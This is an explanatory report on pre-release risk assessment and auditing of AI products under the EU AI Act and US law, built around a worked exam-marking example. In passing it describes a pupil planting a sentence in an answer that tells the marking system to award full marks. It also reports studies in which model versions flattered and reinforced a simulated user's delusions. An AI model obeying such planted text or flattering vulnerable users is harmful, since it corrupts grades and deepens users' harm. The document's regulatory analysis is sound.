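# Risk assessment and audit of AI products before release in the European Union and the United States

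## What a pre-release assessment is and who can require one

A pre-release assessment of an AI product is a structured examination of the harm the product could do, finished before users get access to it. The company that built the product may do the whole assessment itself, or a customer, an outside firm or a public authority may check its work. In the European Union, the duty to assess comes mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member country. The United States has no general federal AI statute, so who has to assess what depends on sector regulators, state and city laws, lawsuits and voluntary schemes.

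An assessment can cover the model (the trained network), the system (the model with its software and safeguards) or the product (the system as a company sells or offers it). One model can be part of many products.

### From intended use to release decision

Risk here means the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act uses this definition (European Commission, *Article 3*), and so does *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards. ISO and IEC split the probability into how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone could still avoid or limit the harm. For example, if a chatbot answered patients' questions about their medicines, the probability of harm would depend on how many patients asked about doses, how often the answer was wrong,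 and how often a patient or pharmacist noticed the error in time.

The assessment starts with the system's intended use. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. It sets the system's "intended purpose" through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a careless advertisement can widen what the provider has to assess. The assessor then adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the provider did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. A parent asking the medicines chatbot about a small child's dose would count, even if the instructions restrict it to adults. ISO/IEC call for particular attention to people whose age, literacy or health puts them at greater risk.

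Next, the assessor lists the hazards (a wrong dose, a missed interaction between two drugs, a leaked health record), estimates the risk of each, and tests the product. For the chatbot, testing might mean asking it several thousand dosage questions and counting the bad answers.

Safeguards come after that, and ISO/IEC rank them. The best safeguard is a design that removes the hazard, such as a chatbot that cannot give doses at all. Next is a guard, such as a filter that blocks any dose above the recommended maximum. A warning to ask a pharmacist comes last. Guards rank below design because they fail or people get round them, and warnings rank last because users ignore instructions. A safeguard can also create a new risk, because a patient whom the chatbot refuses may turn to a worse source.

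The remaining risk is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the company either adds safeguards and repeats the assessment or does not release the product. Tests inform this decision but are not enough to settle it, because ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by "the current values of society" in a given context. They also advise against using the word "safe" where a more exact word will do, because the public takes it to mean free from all risk.

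### Risk assessment, impact assessment, evaluation and audit

A risk assessment is the analytical part of that sequence, which consists of finding the hazards, estimating the risks and judging whether they are tolerable. An impact assessment is broader. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as a way to anticipate effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment, so it also covers people who never use the product. An evaluation measures what a model or system does, such as its error rate or its response to dangerous requests, but does not judge whether the result is acceptable. In an audit, someone who did not build the product checks the product or company against stated criteria and produces a written finding.

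These activities overlap. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI tests, treats an evaluation as a test that auditors run during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. An auditor of the medicines chatbot might verify the company's claim that pharmacists reviewed the chatbot's answers, and then rerun the dosage test.

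Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) counts tests by a model's own developer as audits, which the definition above rules out. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023), audits usually happen once a system is in use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "audited" unless the company also names the auditor and the criteria.

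### Who does the checking

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the standard classification, which comes from older product law. A first-party check is done by the supplier, a second-party check by someone with a user's interest in the product (typically a customer), and a third-party check by a body independent of both. A supplier's statement vouching for its own product is called a declaration, and one from an independent body is called a certification. The state can do the checking itself, as the US Department of Agriculture does with meat, or approve private bodies to do it, as the US workplace-safety regulator does with testing laboratories.

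Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration suitable when a faulty product would do little harm, or when the authorities can punish the seller or remove the product from the market. This test is reasonable for AI. A company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, which is a reason to allow self-checking, but it cannot take back advice that a patient has already followed.

Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving assessment to developers. Developers have blind spots about how outsiders will use their systems, and they have a conflict of interest because the company racing to release also judges whether release is too risky. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Several of the authors work for organisations that perform or promote outside assessments, so they also have an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge, though, that outsiders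 often lack the access they would need to find serious problems. An auditor that depends on the audited company for its income is not fully independent, so Brundage and colleagues want financial ties disclosed and other payment models explored.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to use private auditors where the risk is low, the information is not very sensitive and the volume of work is high. That would leave the riskier and more sensitive work to governments.

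### Why testing the model is not enough

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface through which other software sends it prompts. Most of the public uses it in a chat product, where the company adds hidden instructions, filters and other layers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions, five times each, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models available through the API. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average and more consistent from one run to the next. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between two successive versions of the model. Changing the API's settings, or adding copies of the hidden instructions that circulate publicly, did not reliably close it. Part of the gap may come from imperfect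 matching, because companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the chat window.

Behaviour towards vulnerable users probably matters more than a few points of accuracy, and it can differ far more between a chat product and the API version of the same model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another AI model played a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. The ChatGPT-4o chat product referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API version did, and the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. With ChatGPT-5, the chat product did somewhat worse than the API version. The ratios are rough, because there were only 14 conversations for each combination and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But the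 reversal suggests that testers can't rely on a standard correction to predict the product's behaviour from tests of the model.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) supports the same conclusion. All four models in the study produced a protective response called "safety confirmation" in at least one consumer interface, but none did so in thirty responses through the raw API.

Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the problem with a coffee pot, whose electrical safety standard would be no good if it covered the cord but left out the heating element. Model tests are still useful, and an assessor needs tests of both the model and the product. A fix to the model improves every product built on it, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

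Assessment results also become outdated. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API address twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. Under the AI Act, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

### Two legal traditions

The legal scholar Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart". In European product-safety law, the statute sets essential requirements in general terms, and standards bodies write the technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Before sale, the provider completes a conformity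 assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets those requirements. Under "internal control", the provider carries out this assessment itself. For some products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU country, has to do it. The provider then applies the CE marking to indicate that the product conforms, but the marking does not by itself show that a notified body assessed the product.

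*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains that this approach is based on precaution, tempered by proportionality. Most AI applications face few or no requirements; the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives spam filters and product suggestions as examples in *Risk levels*. The heavy duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that a system's category depends mainly on whether its purpose appears on a list, not on the measured probability and severity of harm. A system can therefore be high-risk in law but have a modest residual risk when measured, or the reverse. For the stand-alone uses on that list, the duties apply only from December 2027.

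In the United States, federal requirements vary by sector, and states add their own statutes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent laboratory tests of children's products, and the Federal Communications Commission requires certification of radio transmitters. Federal policy otherwise encourages agencies to use voluntary consensus standards. The best-known federal text on AI, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary.

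Where no statute requires an assessment, much of the pressure to do one comes from liability. A company that causes harm may have to show a court that it took reasonable care. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard of care for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is unsettled, so a business that deploys one cannot rule out that a court will later find it negligent. An independent audit gives it evidence of care. The pressure is weaker when the harm is hard to trace or the victims are unlikely to sue.

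US law requires independent testing of toys, while EU law lets the providers of some high-risk AI systems assess those systems themselves, so "mandatory in Europe, voluntary in America" is a poor summary of the rules.

### How binding a requirement can be

It helps to place each requirement on a scale, from rules a company can drop at will to permission it cannot sell without.

| Legal force | What it means for the company | Example |
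|---|---|---|
| Private policy | It sets its own rule and can change it quietly | An internal rule to test every new version |
| Public pledge | It announces a commitment, and breaking it costs reputation | A promise to admit outside testers |
| Voluntary standard | It chooses to follow a published text | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| Duty to disclose | It must give out certain information | AI Act transparency rules for limited-risk systems |
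| Duty to assess | It must examine the risks, but may do so itself | AI Act risk management for high-risk systems |
| Duty to be audited | It must obtain an independent check | US laboratory tests of children's products |
| Approval before sale | It must wait for a regulator or an approved body to agree | US certification of radio transmitters |

Requirements can move along this scale when a customer makes a voluntary standard an obligation by writing it into a contract, or when legislators attach consequences to it. Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies base a legal defence on following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management processes, not any particular product, and Dhiman calls it a category error to treat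 a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

A voluntary assessment can be more rigorous than a compulsory one. An audit with deep access to a company's records, for example, can find more than a form that the company fills in alone. But legal requirements also cover companies that would never volunteer, and they carry penalties. Fines under the AI Act run up to 7% of global turnover, whereas ignoring the NIST framework carries no penalty of its own.

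### The harms that assessors look for

ISO and IEC define harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. The EU's AI Act also protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 1, in the ETO Agora online copy). The cases in the EU and the US mostly concern six types of harm.

Harms to safety and health are the most familiar, and include bad medical advice and the failure of an AI component in a machine. Discrimination means worse outcomes for some groups than for others, which an assessor can often measure by comparing results between groups. Privacy harm includes the exposure or theft of personal data. Manipulation includes covert influence on people's choices, some forms of which the AI Act bans, and products that foster dependence.

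The main worries with frontier models are large-scale misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, and loss of control, such as a system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", meaning harm that can spread widely through the many products built on them. Assessors have little past experience to help them estimate how likely such events are. The UK government recommends numerical methods where objective measurement is possible and qualitative ones where uncertainty is high, as it mostly is with these risks.

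Damage to learning does not fit well into the usual lists of risks. Brundage and colleagues include a category for social harms, but the examples in their summary are addiction and self-harm. An AI tutor could answer every question correctly, politely and without bias, and still leave students knowing less than if they had struggled through the exercise themselves. Testing the tutor's answers would not detect this, so the assessor would have to test the students some weeks later, without the tutor.

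## An exam-marking system under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company builds a system that reads pupils' answers in a school-leaving history examination and proposes a grade for each script. A teacher sees the proposed grade alongside the script and can change it. The company sells the system to state schools and a few private ones across the EU. The AI Act explicitly lists this use as high-risk, so the company must follow nearly the whole procedure for high-risk systems.

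The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to an exam-marking system. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 and changed some of the duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's articles with the new wording.

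### Why the exam marker is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or such a product itself, if product law already requires an outside body to check that product. Or its use may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Annex III has four entries for education and vocational training, which cover AI systems intended to:

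- decide admissions or assign people to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's further learning;
- assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitor students during tests and detect prohibited behaviour.

The exam marker evaluates learning outcomes. If the company added a feature that monitored the examination hall for cheating, the fourth entry would apply as well. Education is on the list because, according to Recital 56 of the original 2024 Act, these systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

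Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it describes four kinds of limited task that qualify. Software that sorts scanned exam scripts by question number performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that tidies the wording of comments a teacher has already written improves the result of a finished human activity. A program that transcribes handwriting before the teacher starts marking does preparatory work. The fourth kind is looking for patterns in past decisions. Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's finished marks against that teacher's usual pattern and flags unusual ones.

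The exam-marking system does none of these jobs. It proposes a grade before the teacher has reached one, and a teacher with two hundred scripts to mark will often accept it. Even tools that do these jobs lose the exemption if they profile pupils, which in EU data-protection law means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about a person. A flagging tool that compared each mark with the pupil's own earlier results would probably count as profiling.

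The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give that reasoning to any national authority that asks. The Commission wanted the Omnibus to drop the registration requirement. Parliament and the member states refused and kept a simplified version, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". That seems right, since without it authorities would have no list of the companies that had claimed an exemption.

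Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A school authority that set up a general chatbot to grade examinations would therefore have to complete the procedure itself. The chatbot's maker would have to help by providing documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

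Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. A webcam module that estimated how anxious each pupil was during the examination would therefore make the product illegal, however well the company assessed it. The same webcam could lawfully be used to look for hidden phones, but that would be a high-risk use. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that infers emotion from the text of an essay. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, such as facial images, but the ban does not use that term.

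### Finding and reducing the risks

Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. This process follows the general sequence of a risk assessment, and the company must revisit the analysis when data from actual use comes in.

The main hazard with the exam marker is a grade that is too low, which can make a pupil lose a university place. A grade that is too high can deprive another pupil of a place. Misuse is also easy to predict. Teachers may approve the system's proposals without reading them. A school short of geography markers may use a system built for history to mark geography scripts. Another school may use the system on practice papers to sort fourteen-year-olds into sets, although the company tested it only on final examinations.

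The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a ministry lets a single history paper decide who studies law, it makes every marking error more serious, but the company isn't responsible for that policy.

Osborne Clarke's text of Article 9 lists measures in the same order as the ISO/IEC guide. The first is to reduce risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For example, the company could hide the proposed grade until the teacher has entered one. This would remove much of the temptation to accept proposals unchecked, but also much of the time saved, which is presumably why schools buy the product. Next come controls, such as sending scripts that the system grades with low confidence to a second human marker. Information and training come last. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining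 risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Article does not specify who makes this judgement, which for this product falls to the company.

The company has to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. A suitable threshold might be that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of scripts receive a grade below the correct one. If the company saw its results first, it could always choose a threshold that they meet. It can also test the system in real schools before release, under separate conditions in Article 60.

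Article 9 also requires the company to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. In a school examination, most of the people whose work the system marks are under 18. But the duty is only to "give consideration", so the company does not have to run any particular test or reach any particular result. A company that took the duty seriously would look at factors that an accuracy figure does not measure, such as whether a sixteen-year-old would know that software had proposed the grade, and whether pupils would ever appeal if their parents did not push for it.

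### Data, records and human oversight

Articles 10 to 15 set requirements for the system and its documentation. Most of the requirements use words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so their practical meaning depends on the product.

The obvious training data for an exam-marking system is a stack of old scripts with the grades that teachers gave them. Article 10 requires the company to set out its assumptions about what its data measure, which is awkward here because an old grade records one marker's opinion of a script. If past markers were harsh on pupils with clumsy grammar, a system trained on their grades will mark such pupils harshly too. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must take account of the setting where schools will use the system. A model trained on scripts from city grammar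 schools is a poor fit for a rural vocational college. A system trained and tested on data from its intended setting is presumed to meet this part of Article 10.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 has to be ready before sale. It covers the system's logic, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and the human oversight and cybersecurity measures, among other things. It also contains the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The dates let an inspector check later whether the company chose its thresholds before it ran the tests. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and since the Omnibus, so may "small mid-caps", which are firms that have just outgrown that category.

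Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. The company and the school must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for an examination, because a pupil who sits a paper in May and learns in October that a university has rejected them might start an appeal just as the logs are being deleted.

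Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, what is likely to make it less accurate and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups of people. If the system marks second-language pupils' work less reliably, the school needs to know so that it can plan extra checks.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The company must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the school to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the timetable leaves a teacher thirty seconds per script, the teacher cannot properly check the system's marks, whatever features the software has.

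Article 15 requires the company to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions. The company must also guard against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In an exam, a pupil could attack the system just by writing a sentence in the middle of an answer that tells it to award full marks.

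### Working through a bias test

Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any it finds. The technical documentation must describe how the company measured potentially discriminatory effects. For example, the company might measure these effects for pupils taking the exam in their second language.

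The company collects 1,000 scripts by native speakers and 1,000 by second-language pupils. Two senior examiners mark each script without seeing the system's grade, and a third settles any disagreement. The system gives a lower grade than the examiners did to 40 of the native speakers' scripts and 90 of the second-language pupils' scripts.

The error rates are therefore 4% and 9%, and the gap is 5 percentage points. Another sample of scripts would give a slightly different gap, so the company needs to know how much of this could be chance. The standard error of the gap is

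√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.15 points on either side, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. Zero is well outside it. The system really does under-mark second-language pupils more often, assuming that the samples are typical and the examiners' grades are right.

With 100 scripts in each group and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points. The company could then have truthfully reported that it found no statistically significant difference. A small test can easily miss bias, so anyone reading the documentation should check the sample sizes first.

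The problem is also hard to see in the average. If one pupil in ten is a second-language pupil, the overall rate of under-marking is 4.5%, only slightly above the rate for native speakers. But 10,000 second-language pupils would receive about 500 more grades that are too low than they would at the native speakers' rate (280 to 720, given the interval).

The Act doesn't specify whether a 5-point gap is acceptable. Articles 9, 10 and 15 set no maximum error rate or maximum difference between groups. With these same results, a company that had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of 8 points would pass even at the top of the interval, while a company that had set its limit at 2 points would fail even at the bottom. Both would have fixed a threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires. An authority could object that 8 points is not "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the gap might violate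 discrimination law whatever limit the company had chosen, but neither gives the company a number to aim for before it sells the system.

The Act may be right to leave the number out, because one figure could hardly suit exam marking, credit scoring and border control alike. The right comparison may also be with human markers, who might have a gap of 6 points themselves. The Act does not require the company to measure the human gap, though it would be foolish not to. The drawback of having no set figure is that the company that wants to sell the product decides, at least at first, how much unfairness is tolerable.

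Some bias tests need more sensitive data than a pupil's first language. Comparing results by ethnicity or disability involves what EU law calls special categories of personal data, which the company normally may not process. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows this where it is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

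The Commission had proposed a plain necessity test, but Parliament and the Council both insisted on the stricter one, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new article also allows deployers to do this testing, so a school authority that distrusted the company's figures could run its own comparison. Parliament and the Council wanted companies to be able to start testing lawfully before the high-risk duties begin.

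### The company assesses itself

Once its tests and documents are complete, the company moves to the conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that for every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, "providers shall follow" the procedure based on internal control. Education is point 3, so the company has no legal route through a notified body. It can pay an outside firm to review the system, but that review would have no formal place in the procedure.

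Internal control, described in Annex VI, requires the company to make three checks. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the exam marker meets the requirements. It also checks that how it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

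The quality management system is the largest part. Article 17 lists thirteen elements it must include, among them procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents, and a description of which managers are responsible for what. The amount of detail may vary with the size of the company.

Providers of biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications, where these exist. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, which may demand further tests, run its own, and in the last resort inspect the trained model. (AI medical devices show more clearly how such reviews work in practice.) By contrast, the exam-marking company assesses itself whether or not a standard exists, though without one it must also work out what counts as passing.

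### From the declaration to the next assessment

The company now signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and states that it meets the Act's requirements. The declaration also states that the company issues it under its "sole responsibility". The company must keep the declaration and the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The exam marker's CE marking has no such number, so a careful buyer can tell that no notified body was involved.

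Before the first sale, the company also registers itself and the system in the EU database. State schools that count as public authorities must also register, and they must not use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the database.

Article 43 requires the company to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system. Extending the system from marking history to marking biology would count, because it changes the intended purpose. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one would probably count too, because the old error rates would no longer describe the system. But if the system keeps learning from new scripts after release, changes that the company set out in the original documentation do not count. A well-prepared company will therefore describe its yearly retraining in that documentation, with limits on how much performance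 may change.

The fines depend on the breach. For banned practices, such as the anxiety-reading webcam, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider that skips the conformity assessment or another of its main duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, it is €7.5 million or 1%. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever amount is lower. An exam-marking start-up with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 for skipping the assessment, while a publisher with a turnover of €1 billion would risk up to €30 million.

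### The school's own impact assessment

Assessing the system's risks requires the school's knowledge of what depends on the grade and who will read the scripts, as well as the company's knowledge of how the system behaves in tests. Article 27 therefore requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services. A state school is therefore covered, and a private school that provides public education probably is too, but a company that marks its own staff's training tests probably isn't.

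In the assessment, the school describes:

- where the system fits into its marking process;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm those groups could suffer, in light of the provider's information;
- how human oversight will work;
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

For the exam marker, the bias test becomes useful in the fourth item. A school with forty second-language pupils can decide to have a teacher mark those forty scripts without the system if it knows about the 5-point gap, which it could not learn from an average accuracy figure alone.

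The school sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, using a questionnaire template that the EU's AI Office has to develop. It does not have to wait for approval. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider, and since the Omnibus it may include parts of the data-protection assessment that it often has to do anyway. This saves work, but it also makes it easy for many schools to submit the same text.

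The penalties for skipping the impact assessment are also weaker. Article 99 sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of a deployer's general duties under Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 27, so any penalty for a school that skips the assessment depends on national law. Each country decides whether and how much to fine public bodies. Article 26 requires the school to tell pupils that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

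### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

Under the original timetable, all of this would have applied to the exam marker from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product has until 2 August 2028.

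The main reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. These standards are supposed to turn requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data into procedures an engineer can follow. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations developing the standards, put a draft on quality management (prEN 18286) out for public comment in October 2025, but key standards were still unavailable when the Commission proposed the delay.

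The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the standards, so that the duties would begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the necessary tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, Cuatrecasas reports. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again. The exam-marking company would then have to document how its own methods met each requirement. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission issue "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a standard.

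Companies that make regulated products may also have to follow AI standards and product standards that don't fit together. A new rule in Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that serve both AI law and product law, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This does little for the exam marker, which isn't part of any regulated product.

Under Article 111, if the company sells the exam marker before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. The rule applies by type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also covers later copies of an unchanged design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

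| First sale of the exam marker | Situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Design unchanged, intended only for private users | Not at all, under the present text |
| Before 2 December 2027 | Design unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Before 2 December 2027 | Significant design change after that date | From the change |
| On or after 2 December 2027 | Any user | From the first sale |

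The date 2 August 2030 appears in the Act's paragraph on systems that were already on the market. The more natural reading is that a new exam-marking system, first sold to state schools in 2028, has to comply immediately, though Cooley and Orrick both present the date as a deadline for public-sector systems in general.

The exception for older systems gives companies an unfortunate incentive to sell early and then leave the design alone, since doing so avoids or at least postpones the assessment. If a company later discovers the 5-point gap and retrains the system to close it, the retraining may count as a significant change and make all the duties apply at once. A private school could be left with the older, less fair version for years because the company chose not to retrain it.

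### What compliance costs

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at around €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the price. The Commission expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 worth of time a year on human oversight.

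The quality management system costs far more. The study behind the Commission's impact assessment estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. This is harder on a ten-person firm with one exam-marking product than on a large educational publisher, which may already have most of a system in place and can spread the remaining cost over many products. For this reason, the Omnibus extends a simplified version of the duty from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones.

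These estimates are five years old and predate both the final text of the Act and the trouble with the standards. The per-system figure also looks low for this product. At €5 a script, a low assumed rate, having two examiners mark the 2,000 scripts in the bias test would cost €20,000. That is more than the Commission's estimate for requirements and verification combined, and the company would want similar tests for other groups and subjects.

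### Is self-assessment too weak?

Under internal control, the same company chose the threshold for the bias test, hired the examiners, decided that the remaining risk was acceptable and signed the declaration. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier developers judge the risk of systems they also want to release. That concern applies equally to a firm trying to win a ministry's contract before the school year starts.

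Mistakes of this kind in exam marking are also hard to catch later. Nobody can see a 5-point gap between groups from a single script, so pupils' complaints will not reveal it, and most schools have too few second-language pupils to notice it in their own results. To find it, someone has to collect and re-mark thousands of scripts. Before the sale, only the company has a duty to carry out such a check.

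The main argument for self-assessment is practical. According to recital 125 of the original Act, the bodies that certify products before sale had experience in product safety, but stand-alone AI systems pose different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A compulsory check by people who had never assessed an exam-marking system might have added cost and delay without finding much. Authorities also retain some control under self-assessment. For ten years after the system goes on sale, the company must hand over its documentation if an authority asks, and it faces fines if it neglected its duties. This gives the company a reason to assess the system properly, as long as it believes that someone will eventually check.

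A notified body would have no legal maximum for the gap either. It could confirm that the counts were 40 and 90, but it would still have to judge whether 5 points is too many. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. If they are right, the choice of assessor matters less than what the standards on data and bias eventually require.

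Even without a legal maximum, an outside assessor could check that the company fixed its threshold before the test, re-mark a sample of scripts with its own examiners, and ask why the company chose 8 points when a competitor chose 2. A ministry that wants this can make an independent test a condition of the contract, without waiting for a change in the law. That seems sensible for a product that affects an entire year group at once.

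Article 43 also allows the Commission, without a new statute, to move education and the other self-assessed uses to review by notified bodies. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work. Evidence of how well internal control works for exam-marking systems can hardly exist before the 2028 examinations.

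## General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The company behind the exam-marking system probably built its product on a general-purpose model from a large developer rather than training its own language model from scratch. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, well before the high-risk duties for the exam-marking system begin, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

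Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. The provider also needs a copyright policy, a public summary of the model's training data and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there. These duties are mostly paperwork. A provider has to assess its model's risks only if the model has systemic risk as the Act defines it.

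### The compute threshold

A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion word fragments, that gives

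6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25,

which is more than twice the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a figure a hundred times lower, 10^23, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all.

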